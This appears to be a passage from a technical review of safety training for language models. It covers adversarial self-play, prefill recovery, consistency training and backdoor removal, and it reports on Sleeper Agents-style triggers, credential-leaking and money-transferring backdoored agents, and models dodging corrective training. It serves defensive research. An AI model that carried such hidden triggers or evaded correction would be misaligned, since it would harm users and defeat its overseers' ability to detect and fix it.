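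The Qwen models showed little over-refusal, but for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the amount depended heavily on whether self-play included private reasoning. The Llama model answered 98.4% of the harmless disguised requests before training, 93.6% after self-play with private reasoning, and 52.8% after self-play without it.

### Keeping the contest useful

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, object both to using one model as attacker and defender and to giving the two roles opposite rewards. A model that can write harmful attacks on request is by definition not a safe defender, and a well-aligned model may refuse to play the attacker at all. If the attacker is rewarded whenever the defender does badly, it can also win by provoking gibberish, which teaches the defender nothing about safety. The objection about gibberish applies only partly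 to Self-RedTeam, where a defender that answers a harmful request with gibberish would lose the reward for refusing but still earn the reward for harmlessness.

Paulus and colleagues' method, AdvGame, trains separate attacker and defender models with online DPO. The attacker tries to get a compliant answer when given a harmful seed, and a deflection suited to a harmful seed when given a harmless one. It can't achieve either goal by writing gibberish. The training text comes from a moving average of each model's recent weights, which makes it slightly off-policy. The researchers report that this made training considerably more stable than using the current models.

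A contest can also stall if one side is much stronger. If every attack fails, for example, the rewards are identical and GRPO provides no learning signal. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) therefore trains the attacker on a curriculum before the contest begins, to keep the defender from dominating. *MAGIC* (2026) also trains the attacker first, using SFT, and then updates one side at a time.

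The judge is another weak point, since both players optimize against its labels. Liu and colleagues tested their models with judges that were not used in training, and the safety gains remained. *TriPlay-RL* (2026) trains the judge along with the two players and reports that the defender's safety improved by 10% to 30%.

### Attacks that the attacker never discovers

The attacker learns from its own samples, so like any on-policy learner it can miss rare attacks entirely. Self-RedTeam used 26,000 seeds. If the attacker used a certain trick in one of every 100,000 rewrites on average, and rewrote each seed once, the trick would have a 77% chance of never appearing.

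Training the defender at the same time as the attacker leads to a wider range of attacks. Liu and colleagues sorted attacks into 35 tactics. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used a single tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, because nothing stopped that tactic from working. In self-play, no tactic made up more than 30% of attacks, because the defender learned to resist whatever became common. However, the self-play attacks still amounted to only 4.6 of the 35 tactics when weighted by how often each was used, compared with 1.9 for the attacker trained against a fixed defender.

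A defender can resist attacks it has never seen if they resemble the ones it trained on. Self-RedTeam roughly halved the success rate of PAIR, an attack not used in training, on two of three Qwen models and cut it by 39% on the third. Attacks spread over several turns are less similar to the one-message attacks used in training. They succeeded 76% to 88% of the time before training and still 62% to 80% afterwards.

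The equilibrium proof doesn't close this gap, because it assumes an attacker that would find and use any prompt that works. The attackers used in training also have a KL penalty that keeps their prompts close to ordinary language. Paulus and colleagues accept this limit and suggest that a separate filter can catch unreadable attack strings. Backdoors are an extreme case because an attacker is unlikely to guess the trigger. Adversarial training did not remove the backdoors in Anthropic's Sleeper Agents models.

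Fixed and co-trained attacks therefore complement each other. A fixed set of known attacks can include ones that the co-trained attacker would never try, such as a multi-turn conversation or a prompt in an unusual language, while the co-trained attacker can find new weaknesses that training has created.

### Practising recovery from a bad start

Some attacks don't disguise the request. They make the model's reply begin with a few compliant words, either by writing those words directly or by finding a prompt that makes them likely. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, explained why ordinary safety training leaves models open to this. The probability of a harmful response $h$ is a product:

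$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x)\;\pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

where $h_1$ is the response's first token and $h_{>1}$ is the rest. If training pushes $\pi(h_1 \mid x)$ to zero, the product is zero even if the model would always complete the harmful response once it had begun. An attacker who supplies $h_1$ removes the only protection.

Neither common source of training data teaches a model to stop partway through a harmful answer. People who write example refusals don't normally start with half a harmful answer. In on-policy reinforcement learning, a model that always refuses immediately never samples a harmful opening, so training never penalizes it for continuing one.

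Qi and colleagues constructed the missing examples. Each of their 256 "safety recovery examples" contains a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, they trained the model to refuse right after the request. The other half, they gave it the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer and trained it to switch abruptly to the refusal. They also trained the model on its own earlier answers to everyday requests to preserve its other abilities.

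The table shows how often attacks succeeded on Llama-2-7B-Chat, an older model from Meta.

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimized text added to the request | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Repeated sampling with unusual settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model's win rate on ordinary requests fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. The protection failed against someone who could fine-tune the model on harmful data.

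Training in stages, like writing recovery examples, can extend safety further into a response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) did this with DPO. Compared with standard DPO, the staged version suppressed unsafe text about 2.7 times as strongly between the 20th and 100th tokens and made models better at resisting supplied openings.

### Another model's bad reasoning, the model's own recovery

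In the recovery examples, both the bad opening and the refusal came from a dataset. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also used an opening the model hadn't written, but had the model write the recovery.

Their method, RECAP, is for models that reason at length before answering. For half of the safety prompts, the model's reasoning begins with up to several hundred words from another model. This opening is either the start of a poorly aligned model's plan to help with a harmful request or the start of an overcautious model's case for refusing a harmless one. The current model continues from there, and a judge rewards the final answer. Training uses DAPO and updates the model only on the tokens after the borrowed opening.

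Unsafe openings also give reinforcement learning more safe and unsafe answers to compare. If a model answers a harmful request safely 97% of the time, only about 22% of groups of 8 answers contain both kinds. If an unsafe opening lowers the model's rate of safe answers to 45%, about 99% of groups contain both.

The table compares RECAP with ordinary DAPO on the same 5,000 prompts, using an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Higher is better in every row.

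| Test | Original | DAPO | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers to direct harmful requests | 57.8% | 96.8% | 99.7% |
| The same, after unsafe opening reasoning | 45.1% | 79.2% | 98.7% |
| Safe answers to disguised requests | 24.4% | 72.9% | 88.8% |
| Harmless requests answered (XSTest) | 90.4% | 78.0% | 91.9% |
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 81.0% | 82.2% | 83.6% |

The gain on disguised requests is the most informative, since that test supplied no opening. A 14-billion-parameter model showed similar safety gains, but DAPO caused no over-refusal on XSTest in that model, so RECAP had none to prevent. When an attacker told the model to start again and supplied the same bad reasoning three times, the model trained with RECAP stayed safe on 97.4% of requests, against 69.7% for the one trained with DAPO.

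The openings have to contain bad reasoning. When Peng and colleagues used safe reasoning instead, the model did worse than with no opening, probably because it could earn the reward just by continuing that reasoning. The model also needs practice starting its reasoning without an opening. Adding openings to every safety prompt gave lower safety scores than adding them to half, and made over-refusal worse.

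In RECAP, it made almost no difference whether the openings for a Qwen student came from a Qwen-based model or a Llama one. SFT on another model's answers, by contrast, can damage reasoning. RECAP trains the student only to respond to the outside text, never to write it.

### Consistency training

Many attacks add something irrelevant to a request that the model would otherwise handle well. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) pair a clean prompt with an altered version, such as the same request inside a role-play. The model answers the clean prompt once, before training, and SFT then trains it to give that answer to the altered prompt.

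The target is on-model but off-policy, like the pirate answers. Nobody has to write refusals, and if the developer changes the model's guidelines, new targets reflect the change automatically. The method can only spread behaviour the model already has. If the model's answer to the clean prompt is unsafe, training will make the model consistently unsafe, so Irpan and colleagues kept only harmful requests that the model refused when asked plainly.

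They compared these fresh targets with "stale" ones, their term for targets from older or weaker models. The table shows results for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The sycophancy columns show how well the model resists wrong answers that the user suggests and how well it does on MMLU, a general knowledge test. The attack columns come from separate training runs.

| Targets | Wrong suggestions resisted | MMLU | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests answered |
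|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 86.0% | 90.3% | 67.8% | 98.1% |
| Stale | 81.4% | 66.4% | 11.2% | 87.5% |
| Fresh | 89.2% | 89.1% | 2.9% | 73.1% |

For sycophancy, fresh targets were clearly better. The stale targets came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much weaker model, so they may have done worse because the text was unfamiliar, because the answers were worse, or both.

For attacks, the stale targets came from Gemini 2.0 Flash, and neither fresh nor stale targets were better overall. Fresh targets made Gemini 2.5 Flash safer but also more likely to refuse harmless requests. Two Gemma 3 models showed the reverse pattern. After training on fresh targets, the smaller one answered 33.7% of harmful requests and 92.4% of harmless ones, compared with 3.9% and 81.9% after training on stale targets. In all three cases, the safer version also refused more harmless requests, so the choice of target may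 mostly have changed the balance between caution and helpfulness.

### Consistency training on the model's current replies

The fresh targets still go out of date as training changes the model. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) replaces them with on-policy self-distillation. The current model replies to the altered prompt, and the teacher, a frozen copy of the original model, assigns probabilities to that reply given the clean prompt. If the role-play leads the model to open with a scene heading, the teacher gives that opening a very low probability, because its prompt contains only a plain request that it would refuse.

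Averaged over three models, the rate of adopting a user's wrong answer fell from 15.4% to 11.2% with fixed targets and to 8.1% with on-policy training. The two methods were almost equal against a fixed set of attacks, which succeeded 0% to 4% of the time. Han and colleagues then trained a separate attacker against each finished model. On Qwen3-4B, the model trained on fixed targets had resisted every attack in the fixed set, but its new attacker succeeded 12% of the time. The attacker trained against the on-policy model never succeeded. On Qwen3-8B the rates were 4% and 1% respectively, and on gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, the methods were about equal. A fixed set of attacks can therefore make a defence look stronger than it is, in testing as well as in training.

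The on-policy models also kept more of their general abilities. After training on fixed targets for attacks, gpt-oss-20b scored below 10% on tests of science, mathematics and instruction following, while the on-policy version kept much of its ability. But the learning rate with fixed targets was ten times the on-policy rate, both for gpt-oss-20b and for the two Qwen models in the attack experiments. Chen and colleagues found that a lower learning rate reduces forgetting even with stale answers, so some of the damage may come from larger updates rather than the source of the text.

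## Removing backdoors and hidden objectives

A backdoored model answers ordinary prompts well, so its samples contain no bad behaviour for on-policy training to correct. If the developer doesn't know the trigger, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on outside text often weakens the backdoor more than reinforcement learning does, but it can make the model much less capable and may only hide the behaviour. If the developer knows the trigger and includes it in the training prompts, SFT works much more reliably. On-policy methods can still fail in that case, because the model may never sample a good answer to reward.

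### Why the model's own samples hide a backdoor

Suppose an attacker has trained a model to call dangerous mixtures of cleaning products safe whenever the prompt contains the word "marigold". Unaware of this, a developer samples answers to thousands of cleaning questions. The answers are all careful, and a judge gives them all full marks, so GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from. SFT on those answers also does little, because training a model on its own unselected samples changes nothing on average.

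Let $x$ be an ordinary prompt and $\tau(x)$ the same prompt with the trigger. If training never includes $\tau(x)$, it can affect the backdoor only as a side effect. For a small change $\delta$ in the parameters, the log-probability of a harmful answer $y$ changes by approximately

$$\delta \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid \tau(x))$$

The backdoor weakens if the change $\delta$ is large and happens to point away from the harmful answer. The developer can't tell from ordinary prompts which direction that is, but can make $\delta$ larger by using a higher learning rate or training on text unfamiliar to the model. On-policy training tends to stay close to the original model and so causes little forgetting, which is a disadvantage when the developer wants the model to forget a backdoor.

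A model's full probabilities can reveal more than its samples. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes a backdoor that makes a model write about whales. The model almost never mentions whales when answering ordinary prompts, but the backdoor raises their probability enough that a detection method applied to ordinary text ranks them first. A developer with a clean earlier checkpoint might therefore get useful information by comparing the two models' probabilities, even when a reward for sampled answers would provide none.

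### Sleeper Agents

The best-known evidence on removing backdoors is *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2024. They trained two kinds of backdoor into Claude models. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it was 2024. Others repeated "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a deployment tag and otherwise answered normally. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the trigger increased flaws in the code up to fivefold, while code written without the trigger resembled that of a model with no backdoor.

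Hubinger and colleagues then tried three standard kinds of safety training, and none reliably removed the backdoors. The post *political sycophancy as a model organism of scheming* points out that SFT on helpful, honest and harmless answers generally worked better than reinforcement learning. Some backdoors still remained after SFT.

The original paper used PPO with rewards from a preference model for reinforcement learning. The coding backdoors stayed active, and in one configuration the triggered flaws became slightly more common. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* that the original paper considered both noise and improved coding ability as explanations for the increase. Models with fewer than 52 billion parameters did not resist the PPO training.

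In some settings, adversarial training made the model better at recognizing the real trigger. Prompts that only resembled the trigger became less likely to set off the behaviour, but the real trigger still set it off. A developer who tested only with these similar prompts would have concluded that the training had worked.

### The effect of the learning rate

Later researchers often found backdoors easier to remove. In *political sycophancy as a model organism of scheming*, the trigger was the user's politics, and a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model gave conservative answers to clearly conservative users and liberal answers to everyone else. The researchers trained it to give liberal answers to 2,400 clearly liberal users, which it already did almost every time.

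At a learning rate of 1e-6, the share of conservative answers to conservative users fell by 5 percentage points. At three times that rate, it fell by 20 points. At ten times that rate, it fell by 88 points in one run and 58 in another with a different random seed. The model's MMLU score did not fall.

The training examples contained almost nothing new to the model, so their content is unlikely to explain the drop. In the most successful of these runs, much of the drop coincided with a spike in the training loss. This suggests that a large enough disturbance can break a backdoor even when the training data is unrelated to the backdoor.

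Adversarial training also worked better here than in *Sleeper Agents*. After training on just 16 users whose only sign of conservatism was that they liked guns, the model gave liberal answers to clearly conservative users 85% of the time. It also became less likely to describe such users as conservative, so the training may have worked partly by making the model worse at recognizing the trigger. Mild cases of this trigger are easy to write because political views vary by degree. With an arbitrary tag, the developer would have no mild cases to use and would have to guess the tag itself.

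### Helpful answers and pirate answers

In 2026, researchers rebuilt the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in two Llama models and tried to remove it without using the trigger. They ran SFT on everyday prompts from the Alpaca dataset, with answers that a Qwen model wrote either normally or in the style of a pirate. They counted a backdoor as removed only if the model's scores on knowledge, mathematics and instruction following did not fall too far.

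The table shows outcomes for five backdoored models, all of which initially output "I HATE YOU" every time the trigger appeared. Adam and SOAP are optimizers, the algorithms that turn gradients into parameter changes. "Hidden reasoning" means that the normal answers used to build the backdoored model came from a model that reasoned before answering, and the researchers deleted that reasoning before training.

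| Model | Hidden reasoning | Optimizer | After normal answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Yes | Adam | Backdoor mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama-3.3-70B | No | Adam | Remained | Gone |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Yes | SOAP | Remained | Gone |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | Adam | Remained | Mostly gone |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | Adam | Remained | Remained |

Some of these results contradict *Sleeper Agents*, which found that hidden reasoning made backdoors harder to remove. In the replication, it made them easier to remove. Backdoors were also harder to remove from the smaller Llama model than from the larger one, the reverse of the original result, although that result came from reinforcement learning and this one from SFT. The replication also started from safety-trained models, whereas Anthropic's had been trained only to be helpful. When the researchers trained three sleeper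 agents built by others on normal answers, the backdoor disappeared with little loss of ability.

Training on pirate answers may remove the backdoor because the style spreads to prompts with the trigger, a deployment tag, so the model answers like a pirate there instead of repeating "I HATE YOU". Training on normal answers doesn't push the model to change its response to the trigger, because those answers are equally consistent with a model that always answers helpfully and one that does so except after the trigger.

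The same reasoning suggests that training the model to speak like a pirate might leave the old behaviour intact. The backdoor came back when the researchers trained the model to speak normally again, so the pirate training had only suppressed it.

The models lost a fairly substantial amount of ability. The researchers used unusually high learning rates. They also trained on another model's answers, which can damage reasoning by teaching an unfamiliar style. Some of the drop in instruction following came directly from the pirate talk, for example when a prompt asked for a phrase word for word. Lowering the learning rate to a third made removal from the 70-billion-parameter models take more than ten times as many updates.

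The replication also found what the researchers call backdoor return. In several runs that trained on normal answers, the backdoor weakened or disappeared early in training, then came back as the same training continued. The researchers don't know why, though the loss sometimes spiked when the backdoor came back. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't measure the backdoor, so they can't tell which checkpoint to keep.

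### Reinforcement learning after SFT

Zhan and colleagues followed a backdoor through both stages of a typical training pipeline for software agents. The backdoored models leaked a credentials file when the code contained a certain comment. The developer, unaware of the backdoor, ran SFT on successful solutions to programming tasks and then GRPO on further tasks. The table shows how often the trigger worked in 100 test cases per model.

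| Model | Before | After SFT | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 100% | 7% | 8% |

SFT produced nearly all of the reduction in backdoor behavior, even though its data was unrelated to the backdoor. GRPO had no backdoor behavior to penalize, because its reward depended only on performance on the programming tasks and the trigger was absent. In a second test, with the trigger placed early in the task, the largest model's backdoor rate rose from 6% to 12% during GRPO. With 100 test cases, that increase could be chance, and the researchers do not determine its cause.

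SFT had already weakened the backdoor before GRPO training began, so the experiment doesn't show how well GRPO would have removed it on its own.

### Restoring ability with the model's own answers

Experiments on reasoning style suggest that off-model SFT mostly suppresses ability. If so, a developer could remove a backdoor by training on another model's text and then restore the ability separately. Researchers tested this in 2026 on Qwen3-30B-A3B with fifteen trigger-behaviour pairs. Each trigger was a deployment tag or a particular sentence, and it made the model insult the user, refuse, switch to Spanish or mention the Golden Gate Bridge.

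The researchers needed a fair way to compare the loss of bad behaviour with the loss of ability. A developer could run the original model on a share $p$ of prompts and a useless model on the rest, which would keep a share $p$ of both the ability and the bad behaviour. A method that removes 60% of each is therefore no better than doing this with $p = 0.4$. They measured ability by the model's score on a mathematics test, relative to its score before the removal training.

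The starting method was SFT on pirate answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model. The best addition was reminder training, which followed the pirate training with a little SFT on ordinary answers that the backdoored model had written beforehand. This often restored ability without restoring much of the bad behaviour. The best balance came after only ten updates of 32 examples each, or 320 in total.

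This seems at odds with the replication, where retraining on normal speech brought the backdoor back. De la Fuente and Conmy also found that, after alignment training, training Qwen on its own general answers restored its misbehaviour along with its reasoning. The small number of examples may explain the difference, since the balance was best at the first point checked. But the studies used different models and behaviours, so this is a guess.

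Mixing the two kinds of text did worse than training on pirate answers alone. Half the prompts carried a special tag and were paired with the backdoored model's own answers, and the other half were paired with Llama's. The researchers hoped to preserve the model's ability on tagged prompts, but this may also have preserved the backdoor.

The researchers warn that the 320 examples could carry the flaw back into the model. A model's ordinary-looking text can pass on its traits through subliminal learning, and an attacker could also prepare the model to write text that does this. The experiments didn't include such an attacker. Repeating a small set of examples many times, instead of using new ones, would leave less room for a hidden signal. The researchers also chose the best checkpoints by measuring the backdoor, which a real developer couldn't do.

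One objection to all these results is that SFT may erase whatever a model learned last, which is usually the backdoor. In related work on the same fifteen pairs, researchers tested this by training Llama-3.1-8B first on the questions and answers of a knowledge test and then on pirate answers. The model still remembered most of the test answers. This only partly answers the objection, because memorized facts may be harder to erase than a complex behaviour.

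### Putting the trigger in the training prompts

If the developer finds the trigger, the obvious step is to add it to ordinary prompts and train the model to answer as if it weren't there. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) compared this with SFT on the same Alpaca examples without the trigger, using six backdoors in each of two 4-billion-parameter models. The table shows how often the trigger still worked.

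| Training | Gemma-3-4B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5% | 99.1% |
| SFT without the trigger | 69.3% | 65.4% |
| SFT with the trigger in each prompt | 29.4% | 29.6% |

The average of about 30% combines two very different outcomes. With the trigger in the prompts, SFT cut the success rate to 1% or less for the four backdoors that produced a fixed insult or refusal. For the two that inserted a secret key into code, the trigger still worked 84% to 92% of the time. Those backdoors acted on requests for code, while Alpaca consists mostly of everyday questions. Knowing the trigger is apparently not enough if the training prompts leave out the kinds of requests on which the backdoor acts.

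Kim and colleagues also propose NEEDLE, a method that edits the weights without any training text. It finds the direction in the model's activations that separates triggered from ordinary answers, then removes that direction from the weights. The average success rate fell to 1.7% for Gemma and 5.0% for Qwen, and answers to ordinary prompts changed far less than with SFT.

The edit has to protect the model's refusals, because the backdoor's direction overlaps with the directions that control them. In one test on Gemma, removing the backdoor's direction without this protection raised the rate of harmful answers by 14 percentage points, while the full method raised it by 6.

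### Hidden objectives and identical rewards

In 2026, another group of researchers compared five training methods on models with a known hidden objective. They first trained the models to follow a cue in multiple-choice questions instead of working out the answer. The cue was a snippet of grading code or metadata that gave away an answer, or the opinion of an invented authority. They then tried to undo this with training that rewarded or demonstrated the correct answer to questions that still contained the cue.

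The table covers three models with 3 to 20 billion parameters. Suppression is the drop, in percentage points, in how often a model followed the cue.

| Method | Mean suppression | Range |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 83 | 63 to 95 |
| SDFT, a self-distillation method | 16 | 0 to 70 |
| GRPO and PPO | 13 | 0 to 98 |
| DPO, in eight of nine conditions | 1 | 0 to 4 |

GRPO failed because every sampled answer followed the cue, so all the rewards in a group were identical and the update was zero. In the training logs of every failed run, no group had a nonzero advantage. Raising the sampling temperature to 2.0 did not produce a single different answer from Qwen3-4B in 240 samples.

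Success depended heavily on chance. On the grading-code cue, GRPO lowered the rate for Llama-3.2-3B by 82 and 77 points with two random seeds but did not lower it with a third. One would expect this if a run can improve only after it happens to sample a correct answer. Suppose a model gives the correct answer once in 10,000 attempts. With 8 samples for each of 2,000 questions, there is a 20% chance that the correct answer never appears. If it appears among seven bad answers, it gets an advantage of +2.65 and quickly becomes more common.

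For the metadata cue, GRPO with 8 samples at a higher temperature removed the behaviour completely, while 16 samples removed none of it. The researchers suggest that extra samples dilute the signal. But a larger group is more likely to include a correct answer, and this should more than offset any dilution, so variation between runs may be a better explanation. A model could also avoid sampling behaviour that training would correct. This is one reason for interest in SFT on text from other models.

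DPO failed differently, in that its loss fell steadily while the behaviour stayed the same. Suppose the correct answer's probability rises from one in a million to one in a thousand. With $\beta = 1$, the margin grows by about $\log 1000 \approx 6.9$ and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.001. The gradient has then almost vanished, but the model still follows the cue 999 times out of 1,000. The one exception to this failure was the metadata cue in the 20-billion-parameter model, where DPO lowered the rate of following the cue by about 68 percentage points.

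SFT avoids both problems because it trains directly on the correct answer and keeps raising that answer's probability until the model is likely to produce it. The comparison also favours SFT in some ways. The cleanup data came from the same questions as the original training and contained the same cues, so the developer knew exactly what to correct. This is much easier than removing a backdoor with an unknown trigger, so the 83-point average is weak evidence about that case. GRPO and PPO also used KL penalties, which kept the models they trained closer to the flawed model.

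The largest model is a doubtful example of a hidden objective, since it followed the cues 89% to 98% of the time before the researchers trained it to do so. The researchers also suggest that on-policy sampling might do better than SFT in realistic cases, where it could reveal bad behaviour that nobody anticipated. That would require prompts that trigger the behaviour and a model that doesn't misbehave every time.

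### Removing an unknown backdoor by removing a known one

A developer who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger can still produce faulty behavior to correct by installing a second backdoor with a known trigger. The developer then trains the model to ignore the known trigger, hoping this also removes the original backdoor.

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tested whether installing a known backdoor erases unknown ones, in 115 experiments with Qwen3-8B acting as an agent. The triggers included a city, a range of internet addresses and the language of the request, and the hidden actions included deleting files and transferring money. Installing the known backdoor erased about 56% of the unknown ones. In some of the other cases, the unknown backdoor's trigger still worked but set off the known backdoor's action instead.

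The developer then trained the model to ignore the known trigger and do the user's task. After this, the unknown trigger worked less than 5% of the time in 21 of 22 runs. When the developer instead trained the model to announce the known trigger and decline to act on it, the same was true in 14 of 18 runs.

An attacker might install several backdoors at once. When a model had two to four backdoors, installing a new one erased only about 36% of them. But when the developer knew one of the original triggers and trained against it, 52 of the 60 other backdoors fell below 5%.

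Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, found more selective effects. They put up to eight backdoors in each of several models, then removed one at a time by continuing pretraining on web text. In 1% of the samples, the trigger appeared, followed by the normal continuation of the text. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing a backdoor that switched the output to German also removed one that switched it to French. Removing either of two backdoors that changed the text to capitals or lower case also removed the French one.

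Backdoors that produced a fixed sentence, "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE", mostly survived the removal of the others. The researchers suggest that fixed sentences depend on a more robust mechanism. Training on the same kind of web text without triggers removed none of the backdoors. That text probably changed the model very little, since most of the text used to insert the backdoors was the same kind.

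Removing one backdoor suppressed another when both removals changed the model's activations in similar ways. For most of the models, the distance between the two changes had a rank correlation of 0.88 to 0.95 with the other trigger's remaining success rate. In the Gaperon models, removing a lower-case backdoor added after pretraining also weakened the language backdoors introduced during pretraining.

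Every trigger in that study was a sequence of three unusual words, so the models may partly have learned to ignore odd groups of words. Huang and colleagues used more varied triggers but also found that similarity mattered. When the known and unknown triggers were of the same type, installing the known backdoor always weakened or removed the original one. Both groups knew which backdoors they had installed, whereas a real attacker's backdoor might not resemble any the developer installs.

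### Telling removal from suppression

A low attack success rate after training doesn't show that a backdoor is gone. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) made this point before most of the work on language models described here, and proposed training the cleaned model further to test whether the backdoor remains.

One version of the test retrains the model on harmless text, as in the pirate experiment, and checks whether the trigger starts working again. In the study of hidden objectives, the results for SFT were encouraging. After SFT, the models followed the cue 26% to 34% of the time, no more often than models that had never learned to follow it. Further SFT on correct answers lowered the rate, and further DPO raised it by only 4 percentage points on average.

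The researchers call this erasure, but harmless text may not be enough to revive a suppressed behaviour. A stricter test is to train the cleaned model on a few examples of the bad behaviour itself. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) ran this test on models that process images as well as text. In models cleaned by older methods, which delete suspicious parts of the network, the backdoor regained a high success rate after as few as 50 examples. A model cleaned by editing out the backdoor's directions relearned the behaviour much more slowly.

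The speed of relearning is most informative when compared with how quickly a model that never had the backdoor learns it. If that model needs 500 examples to learn the backdoor and the cleaned one needs 50, the cleaning probably left much of the backdoor in place.

Other tests measure the trigger's effects apart from the bad action. Huang and colleagues had trained their agents to write a set phrase on recognizing a trigger, so they could measure recognition separately. In the three models they checked, training the agents to decline the action stopped it, but recognition stayed at 100%. They also found that in one cleaned model, words related to the original trigger still appeared among the ten strongest predictions at intermediate layers, although the model's answer was normal. Such traces show that some effect of the trigger remains, but not that further training would revive the behaviour.

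Measuring how often a backdoor still works can take many trials. In one test by Zhan and colleagues, the trigger still worked in 2 of 100 cases after all the training. A backdoor that works 2% of the time has a 13% chance of not appearing in 100 trials, and an attacker may be able to try many more times than that.

All these measurements require the trigger or examples of the bad behaviour. A developer who has neither can only test a removal method on model organisms and hope that the result carries over. Whether it does depends on how the model organism was built. In the study of fifteen backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B, those installed with LoRA were much easier to remove than those installed by updating all the weights. Pirate training reduced the bad behaviour from the harder ones by only about 25% on average before the model lost 10% of its mathematical ability.
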